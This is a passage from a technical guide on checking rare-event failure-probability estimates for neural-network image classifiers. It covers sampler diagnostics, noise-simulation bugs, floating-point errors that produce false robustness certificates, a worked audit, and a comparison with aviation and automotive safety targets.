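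Choosing the best seed is a reasonable way to get a better network, but the chosen network's measured result will tend to be optimistic. When the study split the 100 images into two halves, the digit classifiers' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97. For classifiers that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.31. The Mars networks differed much less from each other, so chance in the choice of 50 images could account for much of the best seed's apparent advantage.

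A failure probability measured on one trained copy therefore applies only to that copy. If the developer retrains the network, even with the same data and settings, the assessor has to measure the probability again. A claim about a training method needs results from several seeds and the spread between those results. The study lists 11 papers that report gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. The largest standard deviations in the study are bigger than any of these gains, but they come from small networks at the most variable noise levels, so they do not show that the gains are due to chance.

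## Checking an estimate before relying on it

A very small failure probability is hard to check directly, but an assessor can check the method that produced it. The six checks below start with problems that have known answers and then move to the network itself.

### 1. A linear model with a known answer

The assessor runs the estimator on the linear example, s(x) = u·x − τ, with as many inputs as the real network and the same numbers of samples and chain steps. For a reported value of 10⁻⁹, τ should be 6.0.

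It is a bad result if nearly all the estimates fall below the true value. Ideal splitting with 1,000 samples underestimates in about 56% of runs because its estimates are skewed, so 18 or more underestimates in 20 runs would be strong evidence of a fault.

Tit and colleagues ran this test 200 times per setting and reported the average of |estimate/p − 1|. This measure can obscure optimistic estimates, because an estimator that always returns zero has an error of only 1, while one that returns four times the true value has an error of 3. Plotting the logarithm of estimate/p, with zeros marked separately, shows optimistic estimates much more clearly.

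A flat boundary is also the easiest case. The earlier examples with two failure regions and with a single ReLU have known answers too, and they expose faults that a flat boundary cannot.

### 2. A small network with a guaranteed interval

An estimate clearly outside a guaranteed interval is wrong, but the interval is a useful test only if its lower limit is well above zero. For ACAS Xu network 3-1, Li and colleagues found an interval of 2.8% to 7.7%, so any estimate too low by a factor of more than 2.8 would fall outside it. For network 3-7, the interval runs from 0.011% to 7.6%, so an estimate could be too low by a factor of several hundred and still fall inside it.

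Neither interval can test an estimator at 10⁻⁹. That test requires a network with two or three inputs, where the undecided boxes can become small enough. Results on such a network reveal little about how well a sampler moves through hundreds of dimensions, so the linear model should have the full number of inputs.

### 3. More chain steps and more samples

On the real network, the assessor doubles the number of chain steps until the estimate stops rising, and then does the same with the number of samples. If the last doubling still raised the estimate by more than the spread between runs, the estimate is too low.

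Varying the number of samples and the length of the chains separately is important, because an estimate can be stable as the number of samples grows even if the chains are too short. Webb and colleagues found no discernible difference between using 1,000 and 100,000 samples on their collision-detection network.

The assessor can also test one level at a time, which takes less computation. The assessor runs the chain from the same surviving samples for M steps and for 2M steps, then compares the scores of the top tenth from each run. If the scores are clearly higher after 2M steps, M is too small.

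Another option is to measure how strongly each sample's final position correlates with its starting position. Tit and colleagues' sampler can use this correlation to decide when to stop, but in their experiments they capped the number of steps so low that this stopping rule never triggered. Their gradient-guided estimates still came close to the reference values, so a remaining correlation suggests a possible error but doesn't prove one.

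### 4. Fresh seeds, with every run shown

The assessor repeats the estimate 20 to 30 times with new random seeds and reports every result. The estimate may be unreliable if some runs give zero and others give positive values, or if the average depends on one or two runs.

A summary can easily omit estimates of zero. Tit and colleagues plot the average logarithm of the estimates, which is minus infinity if any run returns zero. Their graph for MobileNetV2 therefore omits one splitting result, and their graph for ResNet18 omits all of them. The text reports both omissions, but a reader who looked only at the graphs would miss the worst failures.

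Averaging logarithms also lowers the result. If three runs return 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹, their average is 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 10⁻⁹. The ordinary average, including any runs that return zero, is the right one for an unbiased estimator.

### 5. Estimators that fail for different reasons

Importance sampling is a better check on a splitting estimate than a second splitting run with slightly different settings, which can share the first run's fault. It has no chains that can mix slowly, although it can miss a failure region. A gradient-guided sampler and a gradient-based attack are poor checks on each other, because gradient masking can make both unreliable.

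If the two estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, the assessor should look at the failing inputs that each method found. If splitting found only digits misread as "1" and importance sampling found only digits misread as "9", each method has probably missed a region, and the assessor should add the two probabilities. If both found the same region, the higher estimate is usually more credible, unless a single large weight produced it.

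The comparison should also include plain sampling, both at a higher noise level, where failures are common enough to count, and at the real noise level, where it gives an upper confidence bound on the failure probability.

### 6. An attack, and a sampler started from its result

Finally, the assessor runs an attack towards each wrong class, restricted to inputs that the input model can produce. A single failing input refutes a claim that no failures exist, but it does not determine p, because p depends on the probability of the whole failure region. Tit and colleagues point out that the input could be isolated or belong to a large set of failures.

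In the linear example with 784 inputs, the failures beyond the flat boundary at distance 4.75 have a total probability of one in a million. If the network instead failed only within a ball of radius 1 around the nearest point on that boundary, the failure probability p would be below 10⁻⁹⁶⁰. An attack could return that same point in both cases.

The assessor can start a Markov chain at the failing input and let it move only among failures. If the chain reaches inputs that the original estimator never reached, the estimator probably missed a failure region. Importance sampling centred on that region can then estimate its probability. If this probability alone exceeds the reported p, the reported value is too low. The assessor should not put the failing input among the starting samples of an ordinary splitting run, because the formula for p requires those samples to come from the input model.

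### Faults in the code that adds the noise

An estimate can pass all six checks even if the program simulates the wrong noise. A common risk is adding noise at the wrong point in the processing. Suppose the software divides pixel values by 0.25 before they reach the network. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then has a standard deviation of 0.4 at the network. If the assessor adds noise of 0.1 after the division, the noise is a quarter of its correct strength, and a boundary that should be 4.75 standard deviations away appears to be 19 away. The estimate falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁸⁰.

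Noise can also be too strong if the original amount is added after shrinking a picture instead of before, because averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise. Clipping at the wrong stage can shift the average brightness, as in the earlier example of a black picture. A simple check is to save several thousand noisy inputs exactly as the network receives them and compare their mean, spread and correlations with the intended values.

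Random number generators can cut off the tails of the noise. Some programs turn a uniform random number into a Gaussian one by applying the inverse of Φ. If the uniform number has only 24 random bits, the largest possible Gaussian value is about 5.3. A network that fails when the noise in one particular pixel exceeds 6 standard deviations has p = 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, but this program would never find a failure. A network that weights all pixels equally would be almost unaffected, because it can fail without extreme noise in any single pixel. Step 1 should therefore include both kinds of linear model.

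If eight parallel processors start from the same random seed, only an eighth of the samples are independent, and the reported confidence bound is eight times too low.

An attacker may also tamper with the random number generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) studies attacks on randomized smoothing that replace the noise function or alter the generator's bits. According to the paper, an attacker at a cloud certification service can effectively remove the noise from a user's inputs and substitute other noise. For a safety case, the assessor should control the generator and record its type and seeds.

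### Rounding errors and false certificates

Single-precision floating-point numbers keep only 24 significant binary digits, so 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1. A program that stores probabilistic robustness instead of p can therefore incorrectly report perfect robustness.

Rounding can also break robustness certificates. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for failures just inside the certified distance. Their attack moves towards the nearest boundary and then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers. The success rate should be zero, but it was not:

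| Certified classifier | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, 100 inputs | about 50% |
| Linear digit classifiers | up to 23% |
| Two-class digit network, β-CROWN verifier | 2.6% |
| Ordinary digit network, mixed-integer solver | 16% |
| Digit classifier with randomized smoothing | up to 21% |

These attacks count as successful if ordinary software calculates a distance within the limit. Under a stricter rule that accounts for rounding in the distance itself, the success rate dropped to about 5% for the random linear classifiers and at most 0.16% for the linear digit classifiers. Many violations are tiny, and one differs only in the 13th decimal place. These violations disprove the guarantee but do not show that the networks are much less robust than certified.

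Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified distance does not always fix the problem. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that fails at a distance 0.1 smaller than the certified one. They instead use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

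Floating-point rounding can make randomized smoothing certify too large a radius. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) demonstrated this with a classifier that checks whether (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255. The equality always holds in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it held for virtually all noisy copies of a and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

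The researchers extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images divided into two classes. Every image received a certified radius of 3 despite having an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to obtain fake certificates on a known test set.

Their repair draws whole-number noisy pixel values directly, using random 64-bit integers and a precisely calculated table of probabilities, instead of adding floating-point noise to the image. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 if all images share the same noise, or 31.7 seconds if each image gets fresh noise. Sharing noise keeps each certificate valid, but errors can then occur on many images together. Certified accuracy hardly changed for the ordinary classifiers they tested.

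Even a certifier with a machine-checked proof can issue false certificates if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from such a program on three ordinary image classifiers, but only for distances of about two millionths or less. A search at the usual distances found none. Murray then added a bias of one million to each unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the large numbers magnified the rounding errors. Of 9,549 certified test images, at least 24 had a failure within the certified distance. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 did, or 7.9% of the certified images.

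Murray's repair calculates how much rounding can change the outputs for any input within the certified distance, and requires the gap between class scores to be larger by that amount. It takes milliseconds per image and certifies only slightly fewer correctly classified images, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop is larger.

The order of calculations can also change the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 if the computer adds first, but 1 if it subtracts first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such differences to build networks that behave differently depending on the hardware or software they run on. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. They also prove that interval arithmetic can enclose the exact output but exclude the output of the deployed network.

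One advantage of plain sampling is that the binomial bound already includes the effects of rounding, provided the assessor runs the deployed software on the deployed hardware. If the assessor instead tests a double-precision copy on another machine, the bound applies only to that copy.

### From a reported 10⁻⁹ to a defensible statement

Suppose a report gives p = 10⁻⁹ for one image of a handwritten digit under independent Gaussian noise, based on a single splitting run with 1,000 samples and 20 chain steps. The audit results below are invented, but each fault resembles one that researchers have found in practice.

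| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, p = 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | All 20 estimates below 10⁻¹² | The settings are inadequate |
| Small network | Estimate inside the guaranteed interval | No sign of a gross coding error |
| More chain steps | Estimate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁸ and levels off at 500 steps | The reported value was about 30 times too low |
| 30 fresh seeds | One zero, average still 3 × 10⁻⁸ | The new estimate is repeatable |
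| Importance sampling | 3 × 10⁻⁸ in the same region | Slow mixing is no longer the main concern |
| Attacks on all wrong classes | A second region, with a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ | The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

This total is still a point estimate, since a third region may exist. The assessor therefore also draws 10 million plain samples, a number fixed in advance. At 0.003 seconds each, this takes just over eight hours. None fails, which gives an upper bound on p of 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ at 99% confidence. If p is 5 × 10⁻⁸, the chance of seeing no failures is 61%, so the two results are compatible.

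The strongest claim the assessor can defend is that, for this picture and this noise, p is at most 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ with 99% confidence, with a best point estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The bound is 460 times the reported value of 10⁻⁹. More computing power could tighten the bound, but probably not to 10⁻⁹, because that would require 4.6 billion samples without a failure. Running that many would take under two days on 100 processors, but at the new point estimate about 230 failures would be expected.

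A complete report would contain the following information.

| Item | What to state | Entry for this audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input model | Distribution, size, correlations, clipping, and where the noise enters | Independent Gaussian noise, added to the raw pixels, clipped as in the camera |
| Type of answer | Point estimate, upper confidence bound or guaranteed interval | Upper confidence bound, with a separate point estimate |
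| Confidence | The level, and how many bounds it covers together | 99%, for one bound |
| Number of inputs | How many, how chosen, and how many excluded | One picture, so no claim about other pictures |
| Stopping rule | The planned sample size, and any abandoned or repeated runs | 10 million samples, fixed in advance, no restarts |
| Software precision | Number format, software version and hardware | Single precision, deployed version and processor |

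### Comparing the result with a safety target

Aviation targets usually apply to an hour of flight, while p applies to one disturbed input. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures in the "Enhanced" category of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's special condition for vertical take-off aircraft. The limit for minor failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A p of 10⁻⁹ per picture does not show that a system meets the stricter target, because the units differ.

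The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) also uses an average probability per flight hour. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an unofficial explanation, defines this as the average probability of the failure per flight divided by the average flight length.

Suppose a landing camera takes 30 pictures a second for two minutes of a five-hour flight, or 3,600 pictures per flight. Let p be the average probability of misclassification over the pictures the camera actually takes. The probability of at least one misclassified picture per flight is then at most 3,600p, even if the errors are related, so the rate per flight hour is at most 3,600p/5 = 720p. The table assumes, generously, that the audited picture is typical of the pictures the camera takes.

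| p per picture | Limit per flight hour | Compared with a target of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ (original report) | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 720 times too high |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ (new point estimate) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 36,000 times too high |
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ (upper bound) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 330,000 times too high |

If one wrong picture were enough to cause a catastrophe, p would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Showing this by plain sampling at 99% confidence would take about 315 years on one processor.

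Real systems can tolerate isolated errors. If the aircraft reacts only when the network gets two pictures in a row wrong, and the errors are independent, even the upper bound gives a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the target. But if one error in ten persists into the next picture, the rate can be as high as 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. Consecutive pictures show nearly the same scene, so a fragile scene makes both errors more likely even when the noise in each picture is independent. The safety claim therefore depends more on how errors are related than on the exact value of p. The FAA guidance has a separate section on failures with a common cause.

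The guidance is voluntary and describes one acceptable way to show compliance. Its methods are meant to supplement engineering judgement, so meeting a numerical target would not be enough by itself to show compliance.

For automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) instead defines an unreasonable risk as one that is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Missed detections count towards this risk even when no component is broken. To use p in this comparison, the assessor would need to know how often the vehicle meets each situation, how often a wrong classification leads to a crash, how severe the crashes are, and how human drivers perform in the same situations.
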